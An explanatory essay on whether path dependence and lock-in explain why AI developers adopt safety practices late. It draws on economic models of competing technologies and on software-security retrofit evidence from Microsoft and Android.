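# Path dependence in when AI developers adopt safety practices, and why late adoption persists

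## What path dependence means, and how it differs from ordinary delay

A safety practice is a repeated activity or built-in feature meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as filtering the training data, testing a model before release or watching for misuse afterwards. Some AI developers have several of these in place before they release their first product, while others add them after their product has found users. Path dependence is one explanation of why developers who start late might stay late. The term comes from economic history and describes a self-reinforcing process in which early events change which later outcomes are possible or practical.

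A hypothetical company trains a chatbot on text that its engineers scraped from the web in a few weeks, and nobody records which pages went in. The chatbot sells well, and within a year other firms have built products on it. Then a customer finds that it gives useful help with making a toxin. The engineers would like to remove the relevant pages from the training data, but they don't know where those pages are, and retraining would change behaviour that customers now rely on. So they add a filter that blocks some questions, and they start on the next model with the same scraped text.

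Early choices may have made the better fix too expensive. Economists call this lock-in, where switching costs more than whoever would have to switch is willing to pay. Or perhaps the company would not have paid for the better fix even on its first day, and the filter is good enough for its purposes. In both cases, an outsider sees a safeguard that arrives late and covers little, but the remedies differ. Help has to come early if early choices do the damage, whereas a change in incentives could work at any time if the company simply prefers to wait.

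### Where a safety practice can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. The table below treats one of them, connecting the model to a chat interface and other components, as part of release.

| Stage | What happens | One safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather and clean text, images and other material | Filtering out documents that carry dangerous knowledge |
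| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from the whole corpus | Securing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft |
| Post-training | Shorter rounds of training shape the model's behaviour, partly through human feedback | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Release | Developers connect the model to a product and open it to users | Testing for dangerous abilities before launch |
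| Operation | People use the system while developers update it | Monitoring use for signs of misuse |

Each stage of model development builds on the output of the previous one. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a company that wants to change the data its finished model was trained on may have to repeat the most expensive step. It can add a filter or a monitor at almost any point, because these sit outside the model. A developer can therefore be late with one practice and early with another, so calling it "late" means little without naming the practice.

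Developers also combine safeguards from training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. The invented company has lost one layer of defence but can still build others. It could build fewer if it had published its model's weights, because nobody can recall a published model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where the developer can't monitor it.

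A developer has adopted a practice once the practice is in operation and can change decisions, which may be some time after the developer announces it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable, so their publication dates show when a company stated its plans, not when it carried them out. If a developer announces a testing policy in March, runs its first tests in September and gives the testers power to hold back a model the following January, adoption dates from January. Adoption can also come before any announcement, since a company may filter its data for years without telling anyone.

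Whether a practice changes decisions matters because a lab can follow it without it having much effect. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI labs can comply fully with every safety process and still drift towards failure, for instance when testers document a problem but have no authority over the launch. They argue mostly by analogy with the Challenger shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and they concede that consistency with the pattern does not prove it.

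### The keyboard

The best-known case of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which events long past, including chance events, can strongly influence the outcome.

His story begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a patent in 1867 on a machine whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington nearly finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. QWERTY's lead was still tiny at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars soon removed the engineering reason for the layout. The home row of one rival keyboard held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70 percent of English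 words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

Touch typing changed this when it arrived in the late 1880s, because its inventors adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the start. David identifies three consequences. First, a typewriter was now worth more if typists already knew its layout, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, QWERTY machines and QWERTY training each became more valuable as the other spread, so the whole system became cheaper to use. Third, typists could not easily unlearn the layout, which made the investment in training nearly irreversible.

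In David's account, the cost of converting typewriters was falling while the cost of retraining typists was rising, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists. If AI systems work the same way, developers will adapt the parts that are cheap to change to fit the parts that are expensive to change. For example, a company would adjust its filter to suit its existing pretrained model rather than change the model.

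### Arthur's model, with numbers

W. Brian Arthur, an economist, turned this kind of story into a small mathematical model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers are of type R and have a natural taste for A. The other half are of type S and prefer B. The order of arrival is random. Each buyer also gains from every earlier adoption of the chosen technology, because use improves it. Write n_A and n_B for the numbers who have already chosen each one, and let the payoffs be:

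| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Type S | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first, every buyer follows taste. An S buyer switches to A when 8 + n_A exceeds 10 + n_B, which happens once A leads by more than 2. Likewise, an R buyer switches to B once B leads by more than 2. Suppose the first five buyers arrive in the order R, R, S, R, R. The first two choose A, so the S buyer faces a tie of 10 against 10 and, if ties are settled by taste, picks B. The next two R buyers bring the count to 4 against 1 in favor of A. An S buyer would now get 12 from A and 11 from B, so both types choose A and its lead can only grow. If the first five had arrived in the order S, S, R, S, S, every later buyer would have chosen B instead.

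With that rule for ties, A's lead moves up or down by one with equal odds until it reaches 3 in either direction. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a worked treatment of the mathematics, describes this process as a random walk with absorbing barriers, a form of the gambler's ruin problem. When A leads by d, its chance of winning is (3 + d)/6. That chance starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the first buyer is an R, and reaches five sixths at a lead of 2. On average, it takes nine arrivals for either technology to gain a lead of 3, after which the outcome is permanent.

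The payment needed to move a buyer back to B grows with A's lead. When A is 3 ahead, slightly more than 1 would be enough for the next S buyer. When A is 20 ahead, the payment must exceed 18 for an S buyer and 22 for an R buyer. Arthur therefore concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once lock-in has occurred. This also gives outside observers a way to recognise lock-in, since small incentives should have no visible effect.

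For AI, A might stand for releasing first and patching later, and B for building safeguards in. The adopters could be firms, each of which adds to a common stock of tools and trained engineers, or successive projects inside one firm. Arthur's mathematics shows what follows if payoffs rise with adoption, but not whether they do in AI development. Rising payoffs could also help late developers, since every firm that builds safeguards in may improve the tools for the next one, which would make B easier to adopt for a company that has so far chosen A.

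### What makes a path reinforce itself

Sunk cost is the mechanism people mention first, but it is the weakest on its own. Money already spent is gone whatever a company does next, so it should not affect the next decision. It can still have an indirect effect. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, explain that a firm will rationally keep an inferior technology while running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, do not count past investment by itself as path dependence, because then every investment would qualify. They look for a mechanism that makes switching harder over time.

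Learning can keep a team on its existing path. A team that has shipped five products with the same tools works faster with them than with anything new, and that advantage rarely transfers. The need to coordinate with others can have the same effect. The economic history entry *Path Dependence* describes how railway lines kept an established track gauge because trains had to pass onto neighbouring track. A line that wanted to change had to pay to convert its own track and also persuade its neighbours. An AI developer whose customers have built on a particular model is in a similar position.

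Complementary parts reinforce a path when each is worth more in combination with the others. The 737 MAX is an example. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing put larger engines on an airframe that was not designed for them, because a variant of the existing 737 would reach the market sooner and spare airlines costly simulator training. Boeing then added software to compensate for the change in handling, and the software caused two crashes when it acted on faulty sensor data. The airframe, certification and pilot training fitted together, which made modifying the 737 attractive and a new aircraft expensive. The case also shows that lock-in is hard to separate from commercial interest, since modification was faster and cheaper from the outset.

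Sydow and colleagues add that people adopt what they expect others to adopt. Barkett and colleagues describe a related feedback loop inside organisations. At NASA, each flight that survived damage to its seals made the next launch easier to approve, and they think uneventful AI releases have the same effect. If so, a developer could remain a late adopter because safeguards seem less and less necessary, even if their cost never rises.

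Writers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance more often than to technical merit, and cites the split between downloadable and closed models as a choice that already shapes how the field develops. The split fairly illustrates an early choice with lasting effects, but calling it path-dependent in the strict sense would still require finding the mechanism by which each release makes the next more likely to follow the same pattern.

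### How an organisation gets onto a path

Arthur describes lock-in among separate buyers in a market. A company has managers who can give orders, so lock-in inside it needs its own explanation. Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the preformation phase, the organisation has a wide choice, though its existing rules and culture already influence what it does. A decision then unintentionally starts a self-reinforcing process. In the formation phase, that process favours one pattern of action, and the alternatives become harder and harder to adopt. In the lock-in phase, the pattern dominates, and the organisation repeats it even when a better option exists.

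The invented company is a reasonably good example of path dependence. In its first weeks, recording the source of each page would have taken little work. Each product and tool that its engineers then built on the unlabelled text made it more disruptive to switch to labelled text. By the second model, they still use the old text even though they know what is wrong with it. Sydow and colleagues describe organisational lock-in as a corridor with some room for variation, because people in companies always keep some freedom to interpret their routines. The company's filter is that sort of variation. Their real examples include the camera maker Polaroid, which struggled to turn new research priorities into products, and newspapers, whose rules for producing a printed paper kept them from exploiting the web.

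Much of organisations' resistance to change is not path dependence. Imprinting, the lasting effect of conditions at an organisation's founding, sets a pattern from the start, whereas a path forms later and nobody can foresee it. Inertia affects all organisations as they age and grow. Escalating commitment means continuing to invest in a project that was failing from the beginning, whereas a path succeeds for a long time before it turns bad. Finding that a lab still behaves as it did five years ago therefore shows that its behaviour has persisted, but not that path dependence is the cause.

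On this account, anyone who claims path dependence must first identify the rigid pattern, then show a superior alternative that the organisation cannot pursue, and then trace the mechanism behind the pattern and the event that set it off. How an organisation can escape depends on the mechanism. If coordination holds the pattern in place, managers may be able to move everyone to new rules at once, provided each person believes the others will follow. A pattern sustained by accumulated skill is harder to replace, because the new way starts out less effective and may need a subsidy until it catches up.

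### The objection that avoidable error is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history affects present outcomes everywhere, but they deny that this usually means something has gone wrong. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence to make this point.

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects and is costly to undo, but no better choice was available. A company that skips an elaborate data record because it will never need one is in this position.
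- Second-degree: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when making it. The result is regrettable, and given what people knew it was still the efficient decision.
- Third-degree: a better arrangement was both known and feasible, then or now, and people still failed to reach it. Only this degree involves an error that someone could have remedied.

Liebowitz and Margolis accuse writers on path dependence of proving the weak forms and then claiming the strong one. Their main example is another of Arthur's, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better for all once there are more than thirty. Arthur expects lock-in to A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the outcome depends on what the adopters know. If they know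 all the payoffs and expect many others to adopt, they choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the outcome is second-degree path dependence at worst. Third-degree path dependence, the strong form, requires that the adopters not know the payoffs and that someone who does know them fails to profit from that knowledge.

Such a person could profit by buying the promising option and paying early adopters to join. For example, A and B could be two towns that each become more productive as firms move in. With 100 firms expected, a landowner in town B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements, while a landowner in town A could spend only 1,450. The landowner in B can therefore outbid the one in A despite B's poor start.

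Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the classic cases. Their earlier work disputes the evidence against QWERTY. They report that Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years, but that VHS machines outsold it within months of RCA's launch in 1977 because their larger cassettes held more tape and recorded for longer. Betamax's early lead did not lock in the market. Sydow and colleagues, writing fourteen years after Liebowitz and Margolis, still call Beta the technologically superior standard, which suggests that the examples are repeated without much scrutiny. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), David rejected Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence as of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy.

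The objection may be weaker for AI safety. Buying out the better option works when an owner can collect the gains, but many of the gains from safer AI go to people who never deal with the developer. The market may therefore fail to reach the better outcome, though this failure does not depend on past choices. A new company with no old code or customers would have the same reason to spend too little on protecting strangers. Showing that society would gain from earlier safeguards is therefore not enough to show that developers are stuck because of earlier choices.

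### Waiting without being stuck

In Arthur's model, buyers cannot wait, because each must replace a worn-out machine on a fixed date. He says he made this assumption to keep the analysis simple. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that without it, if payoffs rise with the number of earlier adopters and people know this, everyone would rather adopt last. Increasing returns can therefore cause delay in a market where nobody is locked in.

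Ordinary delay occurs when a developer puts off a safety practice for reasons that don't involve lock-in, and it is rational when waiting serves the developer's interest. A developer might wait because better tools are coming, or because the danger still looks remote. Under lock-in, adopting a measure takes more money and effort as the system is built up without it. For a developer who is merely waiting, the money and effort required may stay the same or fall, and the developer will adopt the measure once doing so is better than waiting.

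In practice the motives mix. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises a dilemma described by the historian of science David Collingridge: early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it well, and the harms become evident only as the technology spreads and becomes embedded in society. Early ignorance is therefore a reason to wait, even though the technology becomes harder to control in the meantime.

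### Four premises

The claim that path dependence explains late adoption rests on four premises, and each can fail while others hold.

1. Early choices of architecture, data and people raise the cost of later safety measures or lower their effect. Evidence against this would be a retrofit, meaning a protection added to a system designed without it, that costs no more and works no worse than the same protection built in from the start. The comparison has to include what early adopters spent on measures that they turned out not to need.

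2. This extra cost keeps late developers late. A high price is compatible with prompt payment, so evidence of expensive retrofits does not establish it. The premise would suffer if late starters regularly caught up within a model generation or two, and it would suffer more if those with the most expensive systems to repair caught up as fast as those with the cheapest.

3. Early adopters do measurably better. Without this there is no superior alternative for late developers to be missing, and their path is at most first-degree. A finding of no difference in incidents, revenue or survival would count against it. So would a difference that was already there before adoption, because well-run companies may simply adopt early. "Better" also needs an owner: a practice can benefit the public while costing the company that adopts it.

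4. Lock-in, and not the developer's interest in waiting, explains the delay. Two observations would tell against this. One is a small change in incentives, such as a modest fine or a single large customer's demand, that brings quick adoption with no change in the underlying system. The other is a new company, or an old one training a model from scratch, that delays just as long as developers burdened with old systems. A very large incentive proves less, since enough money can pull anyone off a path. Barkett and colleagues propose a related test for the safety policies that labs keep revising: if the labs are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and if standards are drifting, they should follow the moves of competitors.

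## Software security: what it costs to add protection late

Software companies have been adding security to finished products for decades, so their experience can show whether early choices make later protection more expensive. Retrofit cost is how much more it costs to add protection to a finished product than to build the same protection in from the start. It covers the engineering work, changes to other parts of the product that relied on the old behaviour, delayed releases and disruption to customers. If a company spends $10 million after launch on security reviews that would have cost $8 million before launch, its retrofit cost is $2 million. Published figures almost always give only the total spent after launch, because nobody knows what the same work would have cost earlier.

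The work of adding protection late depends largely on how many other parts of the software rely on the part that has to change. Suppose a programmer forgets to limit the length of a name that users type into a form, and a very long name overwrites neighbouring memory. Fixing this local defect means adding a line of code and testing the form, which takes about as long in year five as in week one. But suppose the company also decided in its first month that anyone holding one secret key could vouch for any user, and every service it has built since trusts that key. To change the scheme in year five, engineers have to find and alter all those services, and keep the old and new schemes running side by side until they finish. Each new service adds to the work of changing the scheme, which is the self-reinforcing mechanism that path dependence requires.

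### The hundredfold claim

Many programmers learn that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix late than early. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, use the term "delayed issue effect" for the general claim that an issue takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. They traced the citations for this claim, and nearly all led to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, or to his related work. Boehm had first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. His book drew on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and its curve for large projects shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches a customer. His curve for small projects is much flatter. Nobody can recheck either curve, because the underlying studies did not publish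 their data points, and two of them leave it unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

A more exact version of the claim puts the cost of fixing an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. People usually credit these ratios to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". *Rubric*, an online investigation of that citation, traces them through a textbook by Roger Pressman to a set of IBM course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal training programme, not a research body, and no one has found the project data behind the numbers, if any existed.

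Weak evidence spread because writers cited one another. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine references on the cost of errors, and Menzies and colleagues found that only one, Boehm's book, used real project data. Several of the others used made-up examples. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, checked the four undergraduate textbooks he still owned and found that all four taught the exponential rise in cost.

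Some better-documented projects show a much smaller effect. Certain non-critical defects at NASA's Johnson centre took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, the effort per fix rose only slowly over the project, though design changes took about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm attributed the slow rise to the team having dealt with the architectural risks at the start. If he was right, the project is evidence that late fixes can take little effort once the big design decisions are sound, but it doesn't show what happens when they are not.

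### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect was introduced and the phase in which it was removed. The researchers calculated the time per fix by dividing the time a team spent on a checking task by the number of defects it removed during that task. For example, if three people each spend half an hour reviewing a design and fix nine defects, the time per fix is ten minutes. This includes finding the problem, repairing it and checking the repair.

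This method probably overstates the cost of late fixes. A long test run counts in full even if it turns up only two defects, so each of the two looks expensive. The researchers still found only modest increases:

| Where the error arose | Earliest check, median minutes per defect | Latest check, median minutes per defect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 (unit test) | 3.0 |
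| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 24 (system test) | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 (design review) | 14 (acceptance test) | 1.3 |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 16 (acceptance test) | 1.6 |

Only the increase for planning errors was statistically significant. Among the slower fixes, at the 90th percentile, the time to fix a requirements error tripled from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing, far less than a hundredfold increase.

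For these teams, the study rules out the steep curve in the textbooks, but not a smaller increase. Menzies and colleagues looked for a very large effect, which they defined as an issue taking longer to fix in a late phase than in all the earlier phases combined. Fix times also varied so much within each phase that the study could have missed a real increase of 30 or 50 percent.

The teams were also unusual. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method developed and promoted by the employer of two of the paper's four authors. Developers check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes, colleagues then inspect it, and a trained coach reviews the records. These teams removed 44 percent of their defects before they started coding. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. Menzies and colleagues do not extend their findings beyond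 teams of this kind. One reading is that good habits keep late fixes from taking much more effort than early ones, in which case the effort may well rise steeply with delay at a company with poor habits.

The researchers also had no data from after delivery. They reply that earlier writers reported a steep rise before delivery, so it should have appeared in their data too. That is a fair answer to Boehm, but it helps less with late safety measures, since some costs begin only at release, when customers have to install a patch or have built their own tools around the flawed behaviour.

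The larger gap concerns architecture. About a quarter of the fixes were simple documentation changes, and the researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones. A team that exists for two months also seldom has to undo a decision that ten years of other people's work depends on. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an aircraft carrier, where a bad early decision about the basic design may be too expensive to change, while a team building one radar display within that design can revise its work freely. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter essay on this literature, tentatively reaches a similar view. It cites an analysis by the researcher Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix were things like features interfering with one another and unacceptable performance across the whole system, which are mostly design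 problems.

Delay by itself seems to add little to the cost of fixing local defects in a well-run team. Nobody seems to have a comparable data set for design decisions, so we have to turn to case histories to judge whether delay adds a lot to the cost of changing them.

### Microsoft stops work

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's server software. Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, recalls in a staff history the company published that some customers began to reconsider using its web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security whenever it competed with new features.

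By then, Windows Server 2003 was nearly finished, and some customers were already running a beta version. "We were jumping into this in the middle of the project," said Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance. More than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work to learn secure programming and search millions of lines of Windows code for flaws. Gates told customers that the company had expected the stoppage to last 30 days, but it lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*.

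Other accounts put the cost higher. Microsoft later said it had spent more than $200 million training over 13,000 Windows staff and reviewing the server code line by line. Howard told Network World that security problems had delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months. Lipner told DevX that the teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products had also stopped work for one to two months each.

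None of these sums is strictly a retrofit cost, because Microsoft would have had to pay for training and reviews anyway. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, write that the push squeezed work that belonged in several phases of development into a short period. The delay and the disruption to schedules are therefore the clearest harms of being late. They call the timing of the review a "historical accident", but they came to see one advantage in it, which is that reviewers of a finished product can also examine code that nobody has touched since an earlier version.

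Microsoft made its emergency response into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. During design, engineers draw up a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it. They scan the code with automated tools as they write it, and feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails. Before release, a security team from outside the product group reviews the result. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior managers authorised the routine around early 2004, about two years after the memo. By 2005 the company was making it mandatory for any software that would handle personal data, connect to the internet or run inside an organisation.

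The early results looked very good. In the first 320 days after release, Microsoft issued 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for Windows Server 2003. Gates published those numbers, and a Microsoft security engineer repeated them and added two more comparisons. SQL Server 2000 had 13 bulletins in the 15 months before a service pack that included the new security work, and 3 in the 15 months after it. A similar before-and-after comparison for Exchange 2000, using 21-month periods, showed a drop from 7 to 1.

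A split as uneven as 40 to 9 would hardly ever arise by chance if the two products had been equally prone to bulletins. But all the numbers come from Microsoft, which had paid for the security work and decided both when to issue a bulletin and how to rate it. It had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so staff rated those bulletins afterwards. Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to claim conclusively that the lifecycle works, and they point out that the samples are small. Reports of flaws also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how a company writes code. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) quotes Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security flaws, calling 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" even for Microsoft's existing systems. Windows Server 2003 was not yet on sale, so that quiet year cannot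 directly explain the drop, but it shows how much the number of reported flaws can vary.

Some of the improvement probably came from changes that were easy to make late. A company can switch off a risky feature by default without repairing the code behind it. Lipner and Howard report that the final security review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003. The system's web server had only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that customers had to install separately. The Microsoft case is therefore decent evidence that security work helps even when it begins in the middle of a project, but it doesn't show how Windows would have compared if security had been built in from the start.

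### Whether the gain lasted

Two decades later Microsoft had to start a second emergency programme. In May and June 2023 hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

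The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens a mail server uses to identify users. Microsoft had designed the identity system for its consumer accounts more than 20 years earlier, and staff replaced its keys by hand. The company later automated key replacement in its newer system for businesses and meant to do the same for the consumer system, but did not. In 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. The 2016 key should have been retired in March of that year, but it stayed valid, and no alarm alerted staff to its age.

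A consumer key should not have opened business accounts in any case. At customers' request, Microsoft had built a single list of valid keys for its consumer and business systems. But it did not properly update the code that other programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including business email, accepted either kind of key. Microsoft also used several code libraries for these checks, which made the problem harder to fix.

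After 20 years, the design decision had many dependents. Replacing a key should be routine, but here it could bring down part of the cloud, so leaving the key alone felt safer. Up to this point, the case fits the idea of lock-in fairly well.

Comparing Microsoft with other companies weakens the argument that cost explains its delay. After a 2009 attack by a group that the industry has linked to the same hackers, Google reworked its identity system so that, wherever possible, a database records every credential it has issued. It also automated key replacement where it could. The Board found that the other major cloud providers had also addressed this kind of threat in their architectures. It blamed Microsoft's priorities and wrote that the company had not done enough to rebuild its old infrastructure. The Board gives no costs, so Microsoft may have faced a harder job than Google did. Still,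 Google is a large competitor that had its own old systems and made the change years earlier, so it is difficult to argue that Microsoft could not afford to.

The Board quoted the Gates memo and said the company had "drifted away from this ethos". This does not establish that the gains of 2002 had disappeared. The bulletin counts concerned flaws in software that customers installed, while the 2023 intrusion arose largely from the way Microsoft ran an online service. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the staff history that his division used the Security Development Lifecycle from the beginning. The lifecycle may well have kept preventing coding errors while no one treated an old identity system as an urgent problem.

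The second programme is the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft announced in November 2023. By April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is 374,000 engineer-months, 22 times the 17,000 used in the 2002 Windows stoppage. The initiative covers all of a much larger business, so the ratio does not mean that the same job now takes 22 times as much work. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary by a Windows news site, disputes Microsoft's claim that the initiative is the largest security effort in history, because this time the company did not halt product development.

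Progress has been real but slow. According to Microsoft's own *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target after 32 months, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that engineers had shut down 1.4 million unused apps and closed public access to more than 732,000 resources. These figures give little indication of how many intrusions the work has prevented, but they do show how much can accumulate. Each app presumably took little effort to create, but someone later had to establish that nobody still needed it.

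### Android changes only the new code

Google took a different approach with Android, its operating system for phones. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers can use the memory-safety flaws that result to take over a device. In 2019, these flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

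A full retrofit would have meant rewriting many millions of lines of code. From about 2019, the Android team instead began using safer languages for new code and left most of the old code unchanged, apart from fixing bugs. Google reported in 2024 that the share of flaws involving memory safety had fallen to 24 percent. In 2025 it fell below 20 percent for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, despite a small rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024.

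Google had previously patched flaws in Android as people reported them, added defences that make flaws harder to exploit, and run tools that search for flaws automatically. All of these helped, but the patching never ends, the defences slow the product down, and the tools need constant attention. Adding protection to Android late therefore created a continuing burden, which Google reduced by preventing flaws in new code.

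The new code was also easier to work with. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size in Rust and C++ by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both. The Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent 25 percent less time in review. For medium and large changes, developers had to withdraw Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. If those numbers hold up, a late adopter may save money by switching to Rust for new parts, once it has paid for the initial training.

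Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. That estimate deserves more caution because it compares one flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for the older languages, and researchers have had far longer to search the older code. The Rust flaw was in an image-handling library, and the team fixed it before any public release. One of the older defences, a hardened memory allocator, would have stopped attackers from exploiting it anyway. All the Android figures come from Google, which has promoted Rust for years, though the trend has continued through six years of published data.

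### The arithmetic of decay

Android became much safer even though most of its unsafe code stayed in place. Google's explanation is that code has fewer vulnerabilities as it ages. People find and fix its flaws, and if the code doesn't change much, few new ones replace them. Most flaws are therefore in new or recently modified code.

If flaws disappear at a steady rate, the number left after t years is the starting number multiplied by e^(−t/L), where L is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google gives a range: five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The half-life, the time in which half the flaws disappear, follows from the ratio R:

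half-life = 5 × ln 2 / ln R

For R = 3.4 this gives 2.8 years, and for R = 7.4 it gives 1.7 years. Google calculated the two ratios from average lifetimes of about 4 years and 2.5 years, not by counting flaws in old and new code, so they are only as accurate as those averages.

The longer lifetime comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), a study of eleven open-source projects by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues at TU Darmstadt. The average flaw survived about 4 years, and the lifetimes followed a roughly exponential pattern, as the formula assumes. Flaws lasted about 2 years on average in the Chromium browser but about 7 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where about half would still be there after five years. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) provides an outside check for Android. It traced 549 patched flaws back to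 the code changes that might have introduced them and estimated an average lifetime of 883 to 1,350 days, or 2.4 to 3.7 years. Google's assumption of 2.5 years is near the bottom of that range.

An invented example shows why new code matters most. Suppose a product gains 200 flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, so the total settles at 200 × 2.5 = 500. One company rewrites all its old code perfectly, at enormous expense, then keeps programming as before. After five years it has about 430 flaws. Another leaves its old code alone but cuts new flaws by 90 percent, to 20 a year. After five years it has about 110, and the number is still falling towards 50. Google ran a more detailed simulation, in which the code doubles every six years and the switch to safe languages takes ten. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell sharply there, even though the total amount of unsafe code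 kept growing.

Decay also makes some of Microsoft's early results less impressive. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each tracked one ageing product, which should have had fewer bulletins in the later period whatever the company did. With half-lives of 1.7 to 2.8 years, ageing alone would have reduced SQL Server's bulletins from 13 to between 8 and 10, and Exchange's from 7 to about 4. The actual numbers were 3 and 1, so the security work probably still made a difference, but a smaller one than the raw counts suggest. The Windows comparison is more reliable because it measures two products over the same period after release. However, some of the code in Windows Server 2003 came from earlier versions, so people had had extra years to find its flaws.

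Researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that somebody found, and code that nobody examines may look clean while containing many flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the flaws developers fix are getting older on average as the code itself ages, so some clearly survive for a very long time. These measurements come from a period when people did most of the searching. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that AI systems can now discover vulnerabilities faster than manual review can keep up with. Half-lives should shorten if defenders use such systems first. If attackers do, a large stock of old flaws could become dangerous at once, and leaving old code in place would prove riskier than it seemed in 2024.

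### When a late start is good enough

Android's method works only if the old code is repaired or drops out of use and developers also write new code in a different way. Not every system meets both conditions. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the OpenBSD operating system over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine. Both became more secure with age, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The old code in such a product improves, but new code keeps adding flaws.

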